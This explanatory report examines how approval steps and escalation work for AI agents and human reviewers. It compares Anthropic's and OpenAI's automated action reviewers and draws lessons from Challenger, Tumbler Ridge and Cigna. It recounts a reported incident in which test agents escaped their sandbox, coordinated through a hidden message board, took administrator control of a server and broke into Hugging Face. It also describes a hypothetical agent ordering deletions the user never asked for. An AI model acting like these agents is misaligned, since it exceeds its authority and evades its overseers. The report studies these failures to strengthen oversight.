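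Suppose the engineer asks his agent to "get the export folder ready for the new university". The main agent decides that old exports are in the way and tells a second agent to delete everything from before June. A reviewer checking only the second agent sees a clear instruction to delete those files and a command that matches it. The reviewer doesn't see the engineer's original request, which never mentioned deleting anything. The prosecutor and magistrate in Detroit were in a similar position when they judged the evidence against Robert Williams from a detective's summary.

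Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the handoff at both ends. Before the second agent starts, the reviewer compares the assignment with what the user said. At that point it can still tell that the deletion was the main agent's idea, and it can refuse the assignment. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer goes through everything it did, because even an agent with a harmless assignment can be misled by something it reads while working. If the reviewer finds a problem, it puts a warning at the top of the results sent back to the main agent.

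The return check is weaker than the check before the work starts, because the second agent has already acted and the warning doesn't block anything. The main agent may read the warning and disregard it. The earlier check can stop a bad assignment, but it depends on the same judgement of consent that produces most of the reviewer's misses.

An agent's own permission settings also don't always apply when another agent gives it work. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, when the main session runs in auto mode, that mode overrides a second agent's own permission mode. A company that has given one agent its own permission mode should check which mode applies when another agent calls it. It could also have the main agent attach the user's original request, word for word, to every assignment, so that a reviewer could compare the command with what the user wrote. The extra text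 would cost almost nothing. None of these studies tested this approach.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on limiting where the agent can act. By default, the agent runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in certain folders and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. It asks for approval only when an action would go outside the sandbox. With Auto-review switched on, these requests go to a separate model instead of the user.

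*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the kind of work and the company's sandbox setup.

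| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests and most other actions that no rule already allows | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant results of earlier actions |
| Denials before the agent has to stop | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
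| Overeager actions caught in the company's own test | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The companies used different cases, and OpenAI's were artificial, so the last row doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. OpenAI's reviewer can look at earlier results and make its own read-only checks, so it could confirm that a file belongs to the user before allowing a deletion. Anthropic gives that up so that its reviewer doesn't see the agent's account or any misleading material. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs on the same cases.

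OpenAI measured convenience by checking how often the reviewer approved requests that its own staff had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of these requests from March 2026. This measure treats every disagreement as an inconvenience, but Trębacz and colleagues also warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so the user may have been wrong in some of the other 0.9%.

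With three prompts per 10,000 actions, the user has time to read each one. But the user sees only the actions the reviewer refused or was unsure about, not the 713 it approved. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, the user will learn of it only from the consequences or the records. OpenAI keeps logs of its approval decisions, and an auditor could sample approved actions from them. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

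OpenAI describes Auto-review as an addition to good sandbox design and monitoring, not a guarantee, because it evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox boundary and can still make mistakes. It advises companies that get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. In the data office, this would mean giving the agent a scratch folder where it can write freely, so that requests to write elsewhere are unusual enough to deserve attention.

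### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's reviewer in April on requests whose limits were easy to misjudge. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster that also held colleagues' jobs and jobs with similar numbers. The researchers wrote 128 such requests and fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch. The reviewer judged 160 of the resulting actions. It let through 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%).

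These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but the researchers stress that they aren't comparable, because the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The test used one agent model in an artificial environment, and another model judged most of the results. It is still a useful test of consent, since nearly everything depended on whether the user's words covered a particular item. A reviewer often has to know who owns a job or which jobs match the ticket to decide correctly, but Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see the command results that contain this information. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with the reviewer and 29.7% with no approval step at all.

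In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify a related problem that also affects human approvers. A command's text often doesn't determine what the command does. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because each project defines what "clean" means. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool also damaged a file it should have left alone, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. An approver who reads only the text can't tell the two apart.

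The Caper system runs a coding agent's command in an isolated copy of the project with no internet connection, then gives a model reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay, and if not, the system restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

| Approval method | Tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
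| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's reviewer with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's reviewer with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report of the commands' observed effects, Caper's reviewer prevented most of the damage only by blocking most of the harmless commands too. Asking the model to predict the effects made it safer but no more selective. It could distinguish dangerous commands from their harmless counterparts only when it was given the observed effects.

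The researchers designed both the system and these tasks, so the tasks suit it well. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's own, so this tests the design more than the product customers use. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another team's benchmark, where damage occurred in 19.7% of tasks without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Neither this team nor Ji and colleagues tested OpenAI's Auto-review.

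A trial run can't undo anything that has left the computer, which is why Caper cuts the internet connection, and a program may behave differently the next time it runs. But a trial run would suit the engineer's export script well. The prompt "run export.py?" doesn't show the head of data what the script will do. After a trial run, the prompt could read "this will send a file with 12 columns, including loyalty_card, to the university", and he could compare that with the analyst's condition in a few seconds. In the experiment, adding the report left the reviewer's decision time almost unchanged at about three seconds and raised the cost of a task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

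## Escalating an alert to someone who can stop the work

A model reviewer such as Auto-review can block a command itself, but people who notice a danger often can't stop the work. They have to escalate, which means passing the concern to someone who can. If one person along the way decides the matter is settled, nobody further up hears about it. This happened the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The cause was hot gas escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

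### Where the Challenger warning stopped

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* says that approval for a launch passed through four levels. Contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were at Level IV. NASA's project managers, including the Marshall Space Flight Center managers in charge of the boosters, were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, was at Level I.

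On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch pad to fall to around 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal the joint in time. At 5:45 p.m. they explained this to NASA in a conference call. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood them to be recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions to look into. Lovingood advised him to alert Aldrich. Reinartz didn't, and later confirmed to the commission that this was his decision.

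In a second call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Bob Lund, presented a written recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

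Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision without them. The most senior, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When Thiokol rejoined the call, it recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

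At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the weather at sea, which was driving back the booster recovery ships. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the O-ring concern had been "a Level III issue that had been resolved". At five the next morning, they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the two sides had settled it. Lucas also saw Thiokol's fax recommending the launch. He knew some people at Thiokol had at first wanted to wait for 53°F, but he was outside the formal launch chain and told neither Aldrich nor Moore. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

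The warning therefore stopped at Level III, one step below Aldrich, who managed the whole programme. Mulloy's reasoning has some merit, because sending Aldrich every settled argument would have overwhelmed him. But Thiokol had reversed a written safety recommendation within a few hours, with no new test results and against the advice of its own engineers. A rule that anyone who withdraws a safety objection must send both the objection and the withdrawal to the next level would have given Aldrich the chance to ask what had changed. It would produce few extra messages, because such reversals should be rare.

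Hardy's promise not to overrule the contractor in effect gave Thiokol a veto. It also gave anyone who wanted to launch a reason to argue with Thiokol instead of taking the disagreement to Aldrich. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him.

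### Who had to prove what

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. He changed his mind that evening because he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't.

The evidence was inconclusive. The worst leak of soot past an O-ring had occurred on the coldest flight, at 53°F, but a flight at 75°F had also leaked. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. This gap would normally have been a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch because the burden had shifted to proving that the launch was unsafe. When evidence is weak in both directions, the decision can depend almost entirely on who has the burden of proof.

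NASA's written launch criteria set no minimum temperature for the O-rings, so they did not help Thiokol. Mulloy objected to creating a limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and said it might delay the launch until April. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because the criteria didn't mention surface temperature either.

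The criteria did not capture earlier warnings either. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. The commission found that no system required all levels of management to consider them.

### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

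In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, describes several times when people or monitoring tools at OpenAI had noticed something wrong.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
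|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a shared software server, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and evaluations continued | Agents kept exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required | Heavy use of the server by agents made it crash late on 4 July |
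| 5 July | After the crash, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and installed a rebuilt version with tighter limits | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and, on 20 July, found signs of a link to the attack on Hugging Face | The intrusion had already taken place between 11 and 13 July |

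The responders on 27 June found the source of the activity and understood how the agents were communicating. They still let the run continue, possibly because the evaluation was supposed to involve hacking and the signs of it looked like part of the test. But permission to attack a practice target doesn't include permission to take over the server that supplies an agent's software. Agents had gained administrator control of that server the day before the alert.

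On 5 July, OpenAI responded within hours but focused mainly on a compromised server. It closed the routes the agents had used and told the server software's developer about the flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how significant the agents' messages were. But on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen message-board activity in May. A leader who knew this would have had reason to ask why agents kept looking for ways out, as well as how to close the latest one.

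Even the final discovery depended partly on luck. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had used, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

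OpenAI wrote this account of its own failure, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The account names no individuals, so it is hard to tell whether somebody failed to inform the leaders or nobody had the job of informing them.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

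O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main steps in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". In a statement quoted in Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, OpenAI also confirmed that it had considered a referral. Canadian police say the company contacted them after the shooting.

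Press reports describe more disagreement inside OpenAI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff debated whether to contact the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of the same reporting, states that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to alert the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

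Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the provincial government's allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected such a recommendation. No court has established whether these claims are true. If they are, the concern reached people who could act on it, unlike the O-ring warning.

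### When a company should call the police

Reporting a user to the police exposes private conversations and can bring officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel or venting anger. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think doing so could bring the police. O'Leary's letter refers to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, most of whom will never hurt anyone.

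Because attackers are so rare, even careful reviewers would make many false reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's staff review 100,000 accounts a year that software has flagged for violent content, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. If the reviewers report eight of those ten to the police, but only 1% of the other users, they will still make about 1,000 false reports. With a stricter threshold, they might report three of the ten and 0.05% of the others, or about 50 people. The stricter threshold avoids about 950 false reports but misses five more attackers. The true numbers are probably unknown, because companies rarely learn what became of the users they didn't report.

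A report to the police can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because the police can check whether someone owns a gun or has threatened people before, and a reviewer at a chatbot company can't. American prosecutors have charged another person with conspiring with the shooter online. She has pleaded not guilty, and her lawyers say the government misread the nearly 74,000 texts between the two, according to *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released* (Charlebois, 2026). It is unclear how many of those texts existed in June 2025, so we can't tell whether a police report then would have uncovered any plot.

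The requirement that a threat be "imminent" may have mattered more than the reviewers' judgement. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers could have been right that nothing was imminent, even if the user was already dangerous. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account.

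O'Leary dates the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the shooting. OpenAI may therefore have relaxed its threshold before the attack. If so, checking recently banned accounts against the new criteria might have identified this one. An organisation that lowers a threshold should review the cases that fell just short of the old one, since their outcomes are the most likely to change.

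After OpenAI banned the account, the user opened a second one. OpenAI's system for detecting returning users did not catch it until the police published her name. OpenAI has promised to improve that system, periodically review the thresholds of its automated detectors and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

Critics want companies to have less discretion. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a group of American prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI and other companies asking them to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports the group's complaint that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. Adding crisis teams is useful because a reviewer who can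 only ban a user or alert the police will probably choose the ban in most doubtful cases.

### The lawsuits and the privacy inquiry

By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Teachers and students at the school filed 30 of them (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier at the time blamed those 30 on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

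OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases. It argues that it had no duty to alert the police because the duty the plaintiffs rely on applies to licensed psychotherapists. It also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. OpenAI says that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district count more than 29,000 messages, though the two sides may be counting different things. As of early December, the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

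Where the case is heard may affect how much the public learns. OpenAI wants it heard in Canada, while British Columbia argues that it should stay in the United States, where the chat logs and the company's internal review records are (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on the venue for 17 December. On 3 December, she refused to keep most of the chat records secret and gave the parties until 8 December to file almost unredacted complaints, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The internal review records would reveal more about who knew what, since the chats can't show who at OpenAI read them or what those readers recommended.

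British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but is mainly examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order to hand over documents.

### What happened when nobody intervened

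| | Challenger | Hugging Face | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was known beforehand | O-rings had leaked worst on the coldest flight, and this launch would be much colder | Agents were exchanging messages and had reached the internet without permission | A user had described gun violence to ChatGPT |
| Who knew | Thiokol and NASA's Level III managers | A team in May, then on-call responders in June | The reviewers and, according to the lawsuits, OpenAI's leaders |
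| Who could act | Thiokol by refusing its approval, Aldrich and Moore by postponing the launch | On-call staff could advise a stop, but OpenAI is only now spelling out who decides | OpenAI, by reporting the user to the police |
| Default outcome | The countdown continued | The evaluations kept running | OpenAI banned the account without a police report |

In all three cases, worried people had to persuade someone to depart from the default, but a better way to reach the decision-makers would not have helped equally in each. Aldrich would probably have postponed the launch, or at least questioned Thiokol, if he had seen the written recommendation. OpenAI's incident leaders needed the facts and someone to explain why messages between agents mattered. At Tumbler Ridge, if the lawsuits are right, the decision-makers already had the recommendation, so only a different threshold or judgement would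 have changed the result.

The defaults also differ in how reversible the alternative is. In its first call, Thiokol wanted to delay the launch until noon or the afternoon, and OpenAI could have restarted a stopped evaluation. Nobody can undo a report to the police once officers have read a person's private conversations. It is therefore reasonable to stop a launch or an evaluation on weaker evidence than a police referral requires.

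### Pausing unless an alert is shown to be false

Since the intrusion, OpenAI has been expanding its use of software to monitor its own training and evaluations. The software examines models' written reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after such activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment at once. If they cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity by default.

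This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the opposite of what Lund experienced. But a dangerous run could still continue for about an hour before anyone has to pause it. The rule also relies on people following it, though OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

If work pauses whenever staff cannot rule out a severe alert within half an hour, the time lost to false alarms depends on how many they can rule out by then. Suppose a laboratory has 100 severe alerts a year, five of them real, and its staff rule out 80 of the 95 false ones in time. They pause the work 20 times, 15 of them needlessly. If each pause lasts six hours, the laboratory loses 90 hours to false alarms, instead of the 570 it would lose by pausing for every false alert. There are three needless pauses for each useful one, so the rule is worthwhile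 if a pause during a real incident prevents more damage than three needless pauses cause.

Alerts take up staff time as well as pausing work. If one person each from safety, security and research spends half an hour on every alert, 100 alerts take 150 hours of skilled people's time, often at night. If most alerts turn out to be false, alert fatigue could lead staff to declare them false too quickly. A team with a deadline may also press the monitoring staff to page people less often, which would reduce the number of pauses without making anything safer. An organisation should therefore record who changes the monitor's settings and why.

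The rule also doesn't define a false alert. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to an evaluation, which explained it for the purposes of their investigation. Under the new rule, somebody could mistake such an explanation for proof that the alert was false. In the data office, a scanner might warn that a script is sending customer records to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. Learning that the engineer's agent wrote the script would explain the alert, but the transfer could still be unsafe. The on-call person should have to show either that the transfer didn't happen or that somebody with the authority to approve it had approved it.

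### Who may stop the work and who may restart it

A pause rule works only if people know who can use it without asking anyone else, an authority that organisations call a decision right. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

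With such a list, a responder doesn't have to recognise why a message board matters. They have to report any unauthorised coordination between agents, even after finding an innocent explanation. Mulloy, by contrast, could decide for himself that the O-rings were a Level III matter. But a list covers only what its writers thought of, as NASA's inspection team showed when it didn't pass on its 8°F reading. The list should therefore also include anything that surprises an experienced person, even though this will cause some false alarms.

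Different people should decide when to stop a script and when to restart it. The on-call engineer in the data office should be able to pause the script at night without waking anyone for approval, since the worst likely result is a late export. Restarting it needs more care, because the pause may have stopped the symptom without fixing the cause. The head of data should decide after reading every recent alert about the script, including dismissed ones. At OpenAI, such a review before 7 July would have shown the responders' 27 June finding to whoever approved the restart.

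Giving many people the right to stop work has drawbacks. A nervous engineer could halt a useful project every week, and a colleague with a grudge could do the same. Requiring a short written reason would discourage both. But if the office punishes people for honest false alarms, they will soon stop using the right, and work will again continue by default.

### Judging the decisions in hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, summarises the Rogers Commission as finding that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Thiokol's engineers did predict the danger, in writing and for the right reason, but hindsight may make their warning seem stronger than it was. Boisjoly could not say how likely a failure was, and Mulloy had seen test results that he thought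 showed the O-rings would work at 30°F.

The testimony of the officials who hadn't been told is open to the same doubt. The launch director told the commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known, and he may well be right. But no official could comfortably have given a different answer after seven people had died. It is safer to conclude that the warning would have forced a discussion at Level II than that it would certainly have stopped the launch.

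Knowing the outcome can also make ordinary mistakes look like wrongdoing. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the launch, partly because of early press coverage. She became known for a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the damage seem more acceptable, until people following the rules approved a dangerous launch. If she is right, replacing Mulloy with a more honest manager would have made little difference.

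OpenAI acknowledges that it recognised some early signals only in hindsight. It says its current monitoring software would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Auto-review would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. These claims are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the software needed to find. Judging whether the software is useful also requires knowing how often it pages people when nothing is wrong.

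The Tumbler Ridge reviewers are the hardest to judge fairly. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes conversations about guns that Mother Jones magazine published in the autumn. Some of them may date from after the ban, so the June reviewers may never have seen them. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is similarly limited as evidence, because everyone now knows what the user did.

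A fairer test would use all the accounts that OpenAI reviewed for violence in June 2025. People who don't know which account belonged to the shooter could apply the old and new criteria to the records as they stood that month. If they referred her account and 20 others under the new criteria, the old threshold would look badly chosen. It would be much easier to defend if they referred 5,000 others along with hers, though the police might still prefer to receive all 5,001 reports.

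## Testing whether the approval step catches errors

Reviewing old cases can show whether a threshold was sensible, but an organisation also needs to know whether its approval step catches errors now. The figure it usually has is the approval rate, which, like the override rate for drug alerts, can be the same for a careful approver and a careless one. Of the data office's 1,000 yearly requests, 20 are dangerous. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97%, and so does someone who refuses all 20 dangerous requests and ten harmless ones.

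Occasionally the volume or speed of the decisions is extreme enough to reveal a problem even if nobody has checked which decisions were right.

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a company doctor, whose signature let the denial go ahead. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

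Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken her about a year of full-time work.

If these figures are right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong, because a careful doctor might have rejected most of the same claims. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

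Appeals are a poor way to count the errors. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would never get a second review. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

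Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it designed PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients then sued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one matters little for testing the approval step, since a doctor can follow a fixed list as uncritically as a complicated model.

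In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let some of them continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes giving the two sides until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. The earlier schedule sets the trial for November 2027, so a ruling on whether the doctors' review was adequate is probably far off.

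An auditor with access to the files could answer the medical question much sooner by randomly selecting a few hundred denials and having independent doctors decide each one from the full record.

### Job centres in Poland

Staff at Polish job centres had far more time per decision but disagreed with the computer almost as rarely. From 2014, software scored each unemployed person on 24 questions and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of people were given the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government originally meant the tool to advise staff, who would have the final say. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that staff changed the computer's profile in 0.58% of cases.

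The staff knew how to change a profile, since 49.3% had done so at least once. But accepting a profile required no explanation, while changing it required a typed justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. There were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

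A rate of 0.58% would be reasonable if the program were nearly always right. In *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska conclude that the program failed basic methodological standards. Its data on the unemployed were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to results. These flaws make it unlikely that more than 99% of the profiles deserved acceptance, though we can't infer from them how many were wrong.

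The override rate counts only recorded changes, so it also misses how staff could influence the score before the computer produced it. They asked open questions and then chose the nearest answer from a fixed list that the unemployed person couldn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or "lack of job-search skills" instead. The fixed answers also couldn't record conditions. If someone was willing to commute three hours a day only for high enough pay, the counsellor could only tick the box for long commutes or leave it empty. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018) also mentions clerks who adjusted the profile to what the person in front of them expected.

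The data office could easily repeat the Polish mistake by requiring the head of data to explain every refusal but no approvals. Asking for a short reason for a random sample of both would make the effort of approving and refusing more equal.

### Five measures of an approval step

The office can learn more from seeded test cases, which have known right answers and are placed among real cases. With these and its existing records, the office can calculate five measures.

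| Measure | Formula | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded bad cases stopped ÷ seeded bad cases shown | A low rate, or one that drops late in the day or in long queues |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations shown | Many more errors than the same people make without a recommendation |
| Right recommendations rejected | Right recommendations overruled ÷ right recommendations shown | A rising rate after a run of false flags |
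| Time per decision | Median time between opening a case and deciding it | Less time than a careful person needs to read the file |
| Conditions met in time | Conditional approvals with proof dated before the action ÷ conditional approvals acted on | Missing proof, proof dated afterwards, or proof about another version |

Suppose the office plants 60 requests over time. The scanner wrongly passes 20 dangerous ones, correctly flags another 20 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. The head of data refuses 8 of the dangerous requests the scanner passed, 18 of the dangerous ones it flagged and 11 of the harmless ones.

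He caught 26 of the 40 dangerous requests, or 65%. That figure depends heavily on the mix of cases the office chose, because he caught 90% of the dangerous requests the scanner flagged and 40% of those it didn't. He also accepted 23 of the scanner's 40 wrong recommendations (12 clearances and 11 flags). The office should report the two kinds separately, because a wrong clearance leaks data and a wrong flag delays research.

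Measuring the share of correct recommendations he rejects keeps the office from rewarding someone who refuses everything. He rejected only 2 of the 20 correct flags, but the planted cases included no correct clearances. To see whether he rejects those too, the office can have specialists check a sample of refusals from his ordinary work without telling them what he or the scanner decided.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect and also the easiest to misread. A very short time can prove that the approver didn't read the file, but a long one may only mean that they left the page open while doing something else. If the office sets a minimum time, approvers can meet it by waiting.

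An auditor can check whether conditions were met without planted cases, by reviewing all of the office's conditional approvals, of which there are about 40 a year. If 34 have a column list dated before the file went out, four have one dated afterwards and two have none, the compliance rate is 85%. For the six failures, the auditor should open the file that the university received.

### How many test cases are enough

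A catch rate from a small test is uncertain. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

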